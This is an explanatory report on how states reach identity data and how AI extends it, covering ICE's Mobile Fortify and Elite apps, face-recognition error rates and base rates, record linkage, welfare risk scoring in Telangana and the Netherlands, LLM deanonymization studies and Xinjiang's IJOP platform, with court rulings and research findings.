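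Registration has protected some of the groups most at risk. In 2022, a pilot by UNHCR and Cameroon's government gave biometric identity cards to 6,000 refugees from the Central African Republic, which helped them get education and jobs, according to Scroll.in. Somali Kenyans who registered as refugees got food during a drought, although many of them were later denied identity cards because of that registration.

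In the Dominican Republic, people already on the civil register fared better than those who had never been on it. A law passed in May 2014 recognised the nationality of the first group, at least formally. It required the second group to register as foreigners and apply for naturalisation later, and fewer than 9,000 people registered before the deadline.

Britain's leaked list was also a record of Afghans who had asked for help. By May 2025, Britain had brought 16,156 of the people affected by the leak to safety.

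## How do police and security agencies reach identity data?

Police and security agencies in a functioning state can get identity data less conspicuously than the Taliban, who got theirs by winning a war. They can ask for one person's record, search a whole database, connect the database permanently to their own systems, or buy similar data from a company. The law may also exempt security work from the rules that apply to everyone else.

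Few of these routes depend on a national identity system. The United States has no national identity card, but its immigration agents can photograph a stranger in the street and get back a name.

### Asking for one record

An officer who already has a person's name or identity number can ask for their address, photograph or date of birth from the agency that keeps the register. A judge can check each request, and a bad request usually harms only one person.

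India's Aadhaar Act lets a High Court judge order UIDAI to disclose someone's identity information and authentication records, after hearing from UIDAI and the person concerned. The judge cannot order UIDAI to hand over fingerprints or iris scans, which the Supreme Court had already kept from investigators in 2014. Mexico's 2025 reform allows secret look-ups, so few people will know about a look-up they could object to.

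### Searching everyone's photographs

Police who have an image of a suspect's face but don't know the suspect's name need to search a whole database. In Britain, they can have the image compared with passport and immigration photographs. The campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Privacy International published figures in 2025 showing that searches of passport photographs rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023. Searches of immigration photographs rose from 16 in 2023 to 102 in 2024.

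Those numbers are small, but each passport search compares the suspect with photographs that tens of millions of people provided so they could travel. This function creep happened in a country that has cancelled two identity card schemes.

### Mobile Fortify

American agents can run such a search on the spot with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since 20 May 2025, according to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS)'s *AI Use Case Inventory*. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, owns the matching software, which it buys from the Japanese company NEC. ICE officers were told in a leaked email to use the app on people whose identity they did not know.

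A DHS privacy analysis from February 2025, described in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, gives the sequence:

1. The agent photographs a person's face, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, the system CBP built for airports and borders.
2. If that finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips. The app compares the prints with IDENT, the US government's largest biometric database.
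3. The app shows the agent possible matches, with biographical details.

The app can also read the text on an identity document. After a match, agents may see immigration judges' decisions, including any deportation order, and some information about relatives, according to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that works with immigrants. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images. A frequent traveller may appear many times, so the databases may cover fewer people than that.

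Agents may scan anyone, whatever their citizenship, and people cannot refuse. DHS keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years even when they match no existing record, so it gains a new biometric record of any citizen the app fails to recognise. At airports, CBP had limited how long it kept images and let citizens opt out. Illinois and Chicago argued in a lawsuit that DHS abandoned those limits when it began using the technology on city streets, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*.

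Local police can also get a version of the app. More than a thousand state and local agencies have agreements that let their officers do immigration work, and DHS could offer the app to all of them. One version, Mobile Identify, displays an instruction either to contact ICE about detaining the person or to let them go.

By early 2026, immigration agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents relied on it in Minnesota, where the city of Minneapolis estimated that a federal operation made about 4,000 arrests. In Illinois, state lawmakers objected to agents scanning children, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors*.

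### How often is the app wrong?

The best evidence about errors comes from a single arrest in an Oregon court case. An officer photographed a woman, known in court as M-J-M-A-, and the app returned a "similar person", but the officer wasn't sure it was her. A second search returned somebody else. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai observed that only fingerprinting would have settled who she was, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*.

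A single case doesn't show how often the app makes mistakes. When DHS published its inventory in January 2026, eight months after agents started using the app, it listed testing, the impact assessment, operator training and the appeal process as still in progress. Tests of other software give some reason for concern, though NEC's software may do much better. In a 2025 DHS-sponsored study, some systems built on older methods detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but only about 76% of darker-skinned people under certain conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

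DHS defends the app as a lawful tool that supports "accurate identity and immigration-status verification". It also says the app speeds up arrests and reduces mistaken detentions of people with legal status, according to MEAWW's *ICE turns to Border Patrol's mobile facial recognition tech*. The claim about mistaken detentions is plausible, because a correct match can clear a legal resident who has left her papers at home. To test it, DHS would have to compare mistaken detentions with and without the app, and count the people agents held because of a wrong match.

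An earlier Department of Homeland Security (DHS) policy barred officials from using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington campaign group, noted in a coalition letter (EPIC (2025)). DHS removed the policy from its website in the first month of President Trump's second term, according to a lawsuit covered by GovExec (2026).

A White House rule classes the app as "high-impact" and told agencies to stop using any such system that lacked basic safeguards by April 2026, as FedScoop reported in January. DHS did not publish its revised inventory until July. It had filled in most of the missing entries by then, but ICE deleted the safeguard entries for its licence plate reader and relabelled the tool a pilot, which exempts it from most of the rule. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than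 it answers* quotes a policy analyst asking what had been happening between April and July.

### American courts have limited arrests, not searches

In *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, Judge Kasubhai issued a preliminary injunction on 27 February 2026, finding that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests in Oregon. Officers need a warrant for an immigration arrest unless the person is likely to escape before they can get one, and ICE officers had not properly considered that risk. Government lawyers replied that a January memo from ICE's acting director now required agents to record their reasons for each warrantless arrest. The judge doubted that agents were following it in practice. The government appealed on 6 April, according to Yoder (2026).

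In November 2026 Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). A detective in the town of Florence had allegedly relied only on face recognition to arrest Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud. Osorio later showed that he had not been at the bank. The ruling allows the wrongful-arrest suit to proceed without deciding it. The case concerns local police, but ICE agents who treat a match as proof of identity would face the same objection.

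Illinois and Chicago challenged a "Biometric Scanning Policy", among other practices, in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), published by the Illinois Attorney General. On 30 November Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case without deciding whether that policy was lawful. Many agents had left Illinois before the state sued in January, so the judge found the claims of future harm speculative, according to The Chicago Focal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). The state and city may refile by 1 February 2027. A mobile operation is hard to challenge in this way because the agents may leave before a court can hear the case.

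Two other suits concern people who watch and film immigration agents, an activity the constitution generally protects. In Maine, observers allege that agents used phones to identify them and said the observers were going into a database of "domestic terrorists". The other suit, filed in California in July 2026, involves Nicole Cleland, an American citizen from Minnesota. A Border Patrol agent stopped his car, walked up to her and told her he had "facial recognition", according to EPIC's *Complaint* (2026). Three days later she lost her membership of Global Entry, which speeds travellers through border checks.

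The timing suggests that the scan led to Cleland losing her membership, but doesn't prove it. The Maine case has produced more evidence about how this could happen. According to Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, court records there show that a file ICE opens on a person can feed CBP's border screening.

None of these rulings stops agents from scanning faces.

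### Cameras that look for a list of people

In Moscow and London, police run the search the other way round, checking passers-by against a watchlist.

Moscow's metro has a face recognition system called Sfera that works on everybody who walks past. That includes people who never signed up for Face Pay, a service started in 2021 that lets passengers pay with their faces. By the end of 2022, the Russian rights group OVD-Info had reported 141 detentions of protesters and activists through face recognition. Some of these detentions came just before public holidays. Around Russia Day in June 2022, police stopped metro passengers who had attended earlier protests, and released many of them within hours. The detentions kept them off the streets on a day when the authorities expected trouble.

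The figure of 141 is probably too low, since it includes only people who contacted the group or whose cases became public. It also depends partly on what officers told detainees about how they were found. Nobody has shown that Face Pay photographs are added to the police watchlist.

London's Metropolitan Police park vans with facial recognition cameras in busy streets, mostly to find people wanted by the police or the courts. In February 2024 the software misidentified Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, near London Bridge, and officers questioned him and asked for his fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, asked the High Court to rule that the force's policy was unlawful. They argued that it let officers put cameras almost anywhere in London, so people could not predict when they would be scanned.

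The High Court rejected the claim in April 2026. The European Convention on Human Rights allows police to interfere with people's privacy only under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary interference. An appeal court had ruled against South Wales Police in 2020 because its rules left officers too much choice about whom to look for and where. The High Court found that the Metropolitan Police's newer policy limited those choices enough. The case was about the quality of the rules, so the judgment does not show that the cameras reduce crime.

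London's cameras also keep less data than Mobile Fortify does, because the police force's software almost immediately deletes the biometric data of people who don't match the watchlist.

### Joining the databases

A standing link between databases lets an agency combine records whenever it likes, instead of running a separate search for each question. The United States has built such links without a national identity number designed for the purpose.

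*Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026) reports that DHS now runs bulk searches of driving licence, voter registration and Social Security data. The department has also paid the data company Palantir more than $113 million to build a "dashboard" on each person from sources that include the tax service and Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Agencies had kept these records separate partly so that people would trust them with details of their income and health.

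ICE agents see the result in an app called Elite. It shows people on a map and gives each address a "confidence score" based on how recent and reliable the information seems to be. An officer in the Oregon case compared it to Google Maps. The app marked anyone with an "immigration nexus", which could mean only a past dealing with the immigration authorities, so those marked could include people who had since become citizens. According to testimony, the leads were generally "not accurate".

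ICE used them anyway to decide where to go. Officers went to an apartment complex that one of them called "target rich", read out number plates, and followed a white van registered to someone on a target list without checking who was driving. One agent said his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which may encourage officers to act on weak leads.

DHS also wants one search engine for the faces, fingerprints and iris scans that its agencies hold, WIRED reported in February 2026. Its systems store templates in different formats, so the department would have to convert old records or build software to translate between them. Until it does, the incompatible formats will give people some unintended protection from searches across agencies.

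The Indian government planned the National Intelligence Grid, or NATGRID, after the 2008 Mumbai attacks. It lets intelligence and police agencies query databases that other bodies hold, such as travel and bank records. In 2020, NATGRID agreed with the National Crime Records Bureau to get access to the network that connects India's police stations.

The Hindu reported in December 2025 that NATGRID now also has access to the National Population Register, which covers about 1.19 billion residents and groups them by family. The newspaper said NATGRID handles around 45,000 requests a month. Access to the register is the main new development, but the evidence for it is press reporting, which is hard to check because NATGRID is exempt from India's Right to Information Act.

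The population register is separate from Aadhaar, but officials added Aadhaar numbers to many of its records in 2015, which would help an analyst match those records with bank or phone records. There is no public evidence that NATGRID can search Aadhaar's fingerprints or iris scans.

### Buying the data

An agency that lacks the legal power to collect data can often buy it. Data brokers sell addresses, phone locations and social media activity to governments as well as advertisers. Documents about Mobile Fortify suggested that it might also use data from commercial brokers. In September 2025, ICE signed a contract with Clearview AI, which built its face database from pictures on the internet.

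Flock Safety, another private supplier, has sold nearly 80,000 cameras that read number plates. Its customers include police departments, shops and schools. Gibbons-Shapiro reports that local police ran searches for immigration purposes even in states that forbid their officers to do immigration work. In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had illegally given US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) access to the state's camera data, and ordered the company to stop. Montana has limited this kind of access by barring state agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

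### Exempting security work

The last route is an exception in America's Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people use their rights to speech and protest unless the records fall within "an authorized law enforcement activity". The suit that Cleland joined depends partly on how courts read those words. If watching an arrest from the pavement counts as a law enforcement matter, the ban protects very few protesters.

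Under India's Aadhaar Act, police investigating an ordinary crime need an order from a High Court judge to obtain identity information. In the interest of national security, a senior official can direct UIDAI to disclose it without a court order. A committee of other senior officials reviews the direction without hearing from the person concerned.

### How much does a national ID system matter?

| Route | Example | Need for a national ID system |
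|---|---|---|
| Request for one record | Court order to UIDAI | Any register will do, but a complete one answers more requests |
| Search of a whole database | British passport photos, Mobile Fortify | None, if the state holds enough travel photos |
| Cameras with a watchlist | London, Moscow | None, since police only need pictures of wanted people |
| Standing link | NATGRID, Elite | None, but a shared number makes joining easier and more accurate |
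| Purchase | Number plates, data brokers | None |
| Security exemption | Aadhaar Act, Privacy Act | None, since it covers whatever records exist |

Refusing a national ID card therefore protects people from the police less than campaigners sometimes hope, though it still makes some difference. Mobile Fortify works best on people who have crossed a border, applied for a visa or had their fingerprints taken, and an American who has done none of these may not be in its databases. Aadhaar includes almost every adult in India, so a search of it would miss far fewer people if the legal barriers fell.

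### Does it make people safer?

The public safety case is strongest for London. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces and made 962 arrests, about one for every 3,000 faces. Some of those arrested were wanted for rape or serious violence and might otherwise have stayed free for months. The police counted ten false alerts. Eight involved Black people, though ten is too few to estimate a rate. The figures can't show how many of the arrests the police would have made anyway, or whether the scanning reduced crime.

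In a 2024 study of 268 American cities, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found that violent crime, especially homicide, fell more in cities whose police adopted face recognition earlier. The technology wasn't assigned at random, so those cities may have improved their policing in other ways at the same time. The study is still better evidence of an effect on crime than a count of arrests.

DHS has cited the number of Mobile Fortify scans and its belief that mistakes have fallen. The number of scans measures how much agents used the app, not whether it works. The number of arrests would not show that either, because Judge Kasubhai found that many of the arrests in Oregon were probably unlawful.

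## What does AI add to an identity database?

American immigration agents use two apps that make estimates. Mobile Fortify suggests whose face is in a photograph, and Elite scores how reliable an address is. An ordinary identity database can do neither. It returns the record filed under a given number, if the clerk has the number and the record was filed correctly.

AI lets an official search an identity database with less information. A photograph, a misspelt name or a pile of case notes may be enough for software to suggest who it concerns. The main uses are searching images, joining records, scoring people for risk and reading text. All of them produce answers that are only probably right, so somebody has to decide how many wrong ones to accept.

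### Searching for a face

A face search takes in one picture and returns a list of people. AI matters most in turning the face into a template. Developers train a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, on photographs of people whose identities they know. They adjust the numbers until two pictures of one person produce similar templates and pictures of two people produce different ones. Nobody tells the network which parts of a face to measure. The resulting template is a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. A common similarity score for two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

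*a* · *b* / (|*a*| × |*b*|).

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The software then ranks the people in the database by their scores.

Detectives usually ask for a fixed number of top candidates and look through them. Such a search always returns somebody, even if the person in the picture isn't in the database, so Grother describes the algorithm's false alarm rate as 100%. Airport gates and street cameras instead report only candidates who score above a threshold.

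The best systems are now very accurate when they use a threshold and good pictures. In NIST's one-to-many test in 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found and raised a false alarm in 0.1% of searches for people who weren't in the database, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced, without giving error rates, that it had come first in NIST's search of 12 million people and had cut its errors on a border test by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

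Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people, then searched for it with ten algorithms, using pictures of himself from other years. The 2026 searches ranked him first, with a high score, even when the picture showed him in full profile. With harder pictures, however, one search failed to place him in the top 50, and only one algorithm found him from another picture, ranking him 15th.

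Most of the remaining misses come from very poor images, injuries, photographs taken in childhood and long gaps between photographs. An algorithm from Clearview AI searched 1.6 million border photographs for people who had first been photographed ten years earlier, in their early teens. It missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men, though some other algorithms did much better. Poor images can also produce false matches, because a tiny, blurred face may get a high similarity score when compared with a stranger's.

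Gaps in false alarm rates between demographic groups vary widely from one algorithm to another. In NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), one algorithm raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the test database held more East Asian women (94,115) than East European women (27,994). If each woman could be mistaken only for others in her own group, that difference would account for a factor of about 3.4. That would leave a factor of roughly 60, so the software must be much worse at telling East Asian women apart.

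One-to-one tests also show gaps between groups. Grother reports that an algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics falsely matched young Polish men about once in 16,000 comparisons, and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that developers can reduce these gaps. A police force therefore needs test results that show how the product it is buying performs on the people it will search.

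Having a person review each match, as agencies often say they do, helps less than it might seem because people are poor at comparing strangers' faces. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), which Grother cites, describes an experiment in which people tried to pick the right face from lists produced by passport software. They made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, but specially trained examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

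Better software may make it harder for human reviewers to spot false matches. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) links reviewers' success to the algorithm and its security settings. A strict threshold removes the mistakes that are easy to spot, so the wrong candidates who get through are probably the closest lookalikes.

### When almost nobody in the crowd is wanted

Accurate software can still produce mostly wrong alerts if very few of the people it checks are on a watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. If the system detects 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will produce 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

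- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

The system classifies about 99.9% of the crowd correctly, but only 9 of its 109 alerts are for wanted people, so an officer who responds to an alert has only about a 1 in 12 chance of stopping the right person. This is the base-rate problem. The 100 false alerts result from the large number of innocent people scanned, and there would still be 100 if the software detected all 10 wanted people.

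A stricter threshold can solve the problem when the clue is as distinctive as a face. London's police counted ten false alerts in more than 3 million scans, or about one in 300,000. At that rate, the crowd in the example would produce a false alert about one day in three. The police would miss more wanted people, but most of their alerts would be right.

AI adds less when the clues are weaker. The European Union screens air passengers by comparing their booking data with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) estimates that this would wrongly flag about 500,000 passengers a year at an assumed accuracy of 99.9%. The true accuracy is secret. A person must check each match before passing it on, which should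 reduce the number of innocent people police investigate, but that check still involves examining the data of passengers who were wrongly flagged.

Many people may accept systems that wrongly flag innocent people. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that respondents would accept a false positive rate of 14.7% for air travel, or about one innocent passenger in seven. Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The researchers also wonder whether people give enough weight to harms to others.

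### Following someone whose face is hidden

Cameras often record people without getting a usable view of their faces. Person re-identification software compares whole bodies instead. It takes a picture of someone, or in some systems a sketch or a written description, and returns other images that may show the same person. As in face search, a neural network turns each image into a vector, but here the vector reflects clothing, build and anything the person is carrying.

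Re-identification doesn't supply a person's name. But if one camera on the route gets a clear view of their face, a face search may identify them and link their whole journey to an identity record.

The method works best over short periods, such as a walk through a station. Matching people over days or weeks is much harder because they change their clothes. Hiding faces in the footage offers little protection, since clothes and build remain visible.

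A police force can also acquire this ability unintentionally, because software bought to trace objects such as stolen bags may also be able to trace people. Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, trained software to find particular objects in video, using datasets that contained no people. They then tested it on pictures of pedestrians. It scored up to 87.2% for mean average precision, a measure that reaches 100% when every picture of the right person ranks above every picture of anyone else. Each person mostly wears the same clothes across the test pictures, so the result doesn't show that the software could find them a month later.

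To prevent searches for people, Nguyen and colleagues filtered people out of the searchable index and trained the network to give dissimilar vectors to pictures of the same person. Accuracy at finding people fell below 2%, while performance on other objects dropped by 8 to 12 percentage points. But searching with only part of a person's image, or an item of their clothing, partly restored the ability to find them.

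### Joining records without a shared number

Record linkage means deciding by computer which records in different databases belong to the same person. A shared identity number makes this trivial. Without one, the software must compare names, birth dates and addresses, which people share, change and misspell.

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians in Canada, set out the standard method in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). For each field, let *m* be the chance that two records agree if they belong to the same person, and *u* the chance that they agree if they belong to different people. When the field agrees, it adds a match weight of

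log₂(*m*/*u*).

When a field disagrees, it adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each added point of weight doubles the odds that the records belong together. Agreement on a rare surname adds more weight than agreement on a common one because the rare surname has a smaller *u*.

If two lists cover the same million people, the odds that a randomly chosen record from each describes the same person are about one to a million before any fields are compared. A total weight of about 19.9 raises those odds to even. The values of *m* and *u* below are invented for illustration.

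| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.90 | 0.005 | 7.5 | −3.3 |
| District | 0.90 | 0.05 | 4.2 | −3.2 |
| Date of birth | 0.95 | 0.00004 | 14.5 | −4.3 |
| Identity number | 0.98 | 1 in 10 billion | 33.2 | −5.6 |

If only the name and district agree, the total is about 11.7, and the odds are still about 300 to 1 against a match. If the date of birth also agrees, the total rises to 26.2, and the odds become about 77 to 1 in favour. Agreement on the identity number alone would make a match practically certain. These calculations assume that the fields are independent, but they often aren't. Relatives, for instance, tend to share both a surname and an address.

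Officials can link every pair of records with a match score above one cut-off, reject those below a second, lower cut-off and have a clerk check the rest. Lowering the upper cut-off links more records that belong to the same person, but also more that belong to different people.

The 1969 method is ordinary statistics. Machine learning helps with untidy data, such as one name spelt several ways. A modern system usually cleans the data, discards pairs of records that clearly don't match, scores the remaining pairs, and then groups all the records that seem to belong to one person (Amnesty International, 2024). Discarding pairs early is essential because there are so many. The Indian state of Telangana had more than 380 million records available for such a system, which would make about 72 quadrillion possible pairs.

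AI can partly replace a national identity number. A government that never gave its residents a number, or whose agencies each use their own, can still use it to build a combined file on each person. The file will contain more mistakes, because the software will sometimes attach a stranger's property, job or criminal record to it.

### The rickshaw puller and the car

Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, wrongly linked Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, to a car owned by a man named Syed Hyder Ali. Families who own a four-wheeled vehicle can't get subsidised grain in Telangana, so officials refused Syed Ali's household a ration card. He had cancer at the time and has since died.

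Al Jazeera reported her case in an investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished as *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). A local company, Posidex Technologies, built Samagra Vedika for the Hyderabad police in 2016 to profile people of interest. The state tried it on ration cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. Samagra Vedika combines up to 30 government databases.

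India already had Aadhaar numbers, which can confirm that applicants are who they say they are. But an Aadhaar number can't show whether an applicant owns a car or a shop unless the vehicle and business records also carry it. Telangana used AI to link applicants to records that lacked the number.

Officials could overrule the software, but they had to give reasons and evidence only if they disagreed with it. When Bismillah Bee found the car's real owner and proved the mistake, officials agreed that the software was wrong, then rejected her anyway, saying her family earned too much. The investigation found that this was also untrue. She had been without a card for more than seven years when the investigation was published.

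Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. The software can't have caused all of these cancellations, because the state began using it two years into that period. A re-check that India's Supreme Court ordered in April 2022 provides better evidence. Of about 1.9 million families whose cards had been deleted since 2016, 491,899 applied. By July officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. If they approved the same share of the remaining applications, about 37,000 families in total would get their cards back.

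The true error rate could be higher or lower. Families who applied presumably thought they had a good case, which would raise the approval rate. But most affected families never applied, and Bismillah Bee's experience suggests officials sometimes rejected people who qualified. The state had said that the software attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, and that it had corrected most of them.

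Jayesh Ranjan, the state's senior IT official, defended Samagra Vedika as more transparent than the old inspections, which he said depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. His objection to inspections is reasonable, but the state refused to release the software's code or the format of its data, saying that Posidex had rights over them. Amnesty International tried to audit the software and had to stop because it couldn't get access. David Nolan, a researcher there, said that the government has to find plenty of fraud to justify the cost of such a system, which gives it a reason to tolerate false matches.

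In January 2024, Telangana was using the same technology to decide who would get new ration cards, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

### Scoring people for risk

Once the records are joined, software can rank people by their estimated risk of breaking a rule. A model uses facts about each person to produce a risk score, which officials see as a number or a warning. Developers often train the model on past investigations, so it can learn only from the people officials chose to investigate, and the data doesn't identify people who broke a rule but were never investigated.

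The Dutch government's SyRI system looked for benefit, tax and labour fraud. Legislation from 2014 let agencies pool 17 categories of data, including people's work, property, education, debts and benefits. The agencies used SyRI on whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. A separate organisation replaced names with codes, linked the records and compared them with a secret risk model. It then restored the names of people who matched so that a ministry unit could examine them. Nobody told residents individually that the system had analysed their data. The newspaper de Volkskrant reported that by June 2019 SyRI had uncovered no fraud.

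On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, although it accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. The government had refused to disclose the model and its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. Without that information, nobody outside the government could check whether the system was accurate or whether it discriminated against poor people and migrants.

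The campaigners who brought the case suspected that SyRI used deep learning, a form of AI, while the government described it as a simple comparison of data. The court said it could not establish which was right. It objected to the secret scoring of linked records, so its objection would apply to a simple checklist as well as to a neural network.

Amsterdam tried to avoid SyRI's faults with Smart Check, a model that would pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city developed it. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender and nationality. City staff could see how each fact affected the score. They consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

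Although Smart Check didn't use nationality, in the first tests it wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, probably because it used other facts that were correlated with nationality. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training, and the gap on the test data largely disappeared. In a live trial in 2023, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned it that November.

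The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. For example, a model might screen two groups of 1,000 applicants, with serious errors in 100 applications from the first group and 200 from the second. If it flags half of the faulty applications and 10% of the sound ones in each group, applicants with sound applications face the same risk of a false flag in both. But only 36% of flags are correct in the first group (50 out of 140), compared with 56% in the second (100 out of 180). When the share of faulty applications differs between groups, an imperfect model generally can't equalize both the risk of a false flag and the share of flags that are correct.

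In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare Smart Check with five other state systems, including London's face recognition vans, Moscow's Sfera and a policing platform in China. They expected the features that help authoritarian practices to vary with the type of government, but found them in both democracies and autocracies. These features included administrative data given to police and human checks that staff didn't carry out properly. The comparison is useful, but it groups a welfare pilot with tools of war and mass policing. Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias, found a problem and stopped. SyRI, a Dutch system from a few years earlier, fits their argument better.

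### Reading files and answering questions

Much of what a state knows about people is in case notes, complaints, letters and recorded calls rather than database fields, and somebody used to have to read or listen to it all. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can summarise such material, translate it and pull out names and relationships. A keyword search for "brother" would miss a note saying that a woman's parents have a son in Canada, but a language model could identify him as her brother.

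An agent is a language model that can run searches and use the results to decide what to look up next. An official could ask it a question in ordinary words, and it could search several databases and combine the results. It would still need access to those databases, but the official would no longer need to know how each one is organised.

States have started using language models in this way, although the public evidence shows more about their plans than about how well the systems work. The US Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory lists a Palantir tool that has summarised and translated tips from the public for immigration agents since May 2025. In March 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was building a language model from a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. The military wanted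 to use the model to answer questions about people it was monitoring. The reporters could not establish whether the model was already in use.

In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to give warnings about Uyghurs and other people considered "high-risk". OpenAI's evidence does not show that anybody built the system.

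In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested how well language models could guess personal details from people's comments on Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms. The best model guessed details such as location, occupation and income correctly about 85% of the time, far more cheaply and quickly than human investigators could.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to match pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people. It links these records without a name, birth date or address, using only what people wrote about themselves. In the best result, the system found 68% of the correct matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were right. The best older method found almost none at that level of precision.

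The researchers needed accounts whose owners they could verify, so some of their tests used people who had publicly linked their own profiles. People who are careful to hide their identity may be harder to find. Accuracy also depends on the pool of candidates, for the same reason as in the crowd example. A method that is right 90% of the time in a small test could be wrong far more often when most of the accounts it examines have no match.

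Language models also make mistakes that a threshold can't easily control. They can invent a fact, miss an exception or treat two people with the same name as one, and the summary will read just as smoothly. An official can catch such errors by reading the original files, but that uses up much of the time the model saved.

A national register makes even an uncertain identification more useful. Once a model has suggested a name, police can get that person's address and photograph from the register and use the photograph to look for them on camera.

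## How much more control does this give a state?

Watching people takes a lot of work. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or about one for every 60 people. Even so, it could follow only some people closely, because somebody had to listen to each tape, read each letter and decide what mattered.

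If the cost of this labour limited a state's control, and software can now do the watching, then that limit is disappearing. This argument applies most where the state already has an identity system, because it can then link a face or a phone signal to a name, an address and a list of relatives.

But watching involves several jobs. A state has to collect information, pick out the people who deserve attention, check whether the suspicion is right, and then do something about it. If people do the checking, the number of officers it takes is

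people covered × flags per person per year × hours per flag ÷ hours an officer works in a year.

Software that only finds more suspects adds to the state's work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system covers 13 million people and flags each of them twice a year on average. If a flag takes three hours to check and an officer works 2,000 hours a year, the state needs 39,000 officers. If better sensors triple the number of flags, it needs 117,000. Officials in Xinjiang ran into the same problem. Software saves labour if it also does the checking, or if the state acts on every flag without checking it.

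### What the Xinjiang platform collected

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the authorities detained them in huge numbers, in what the government called a campaign against violent terrorism. By credible estimates, "political education" camps held up to a million people.

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) helped officials choose whom to detain. The police manage it, and a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is the most detailed account of how it works. The organisation obtained the phone app that officials used to send information to the platform and receive tasks from it. Cure53, a Berlin security company, then reverse-engineered the app. They did not log in, so they could see what officials were asked to do through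 the app but very little of the central system.

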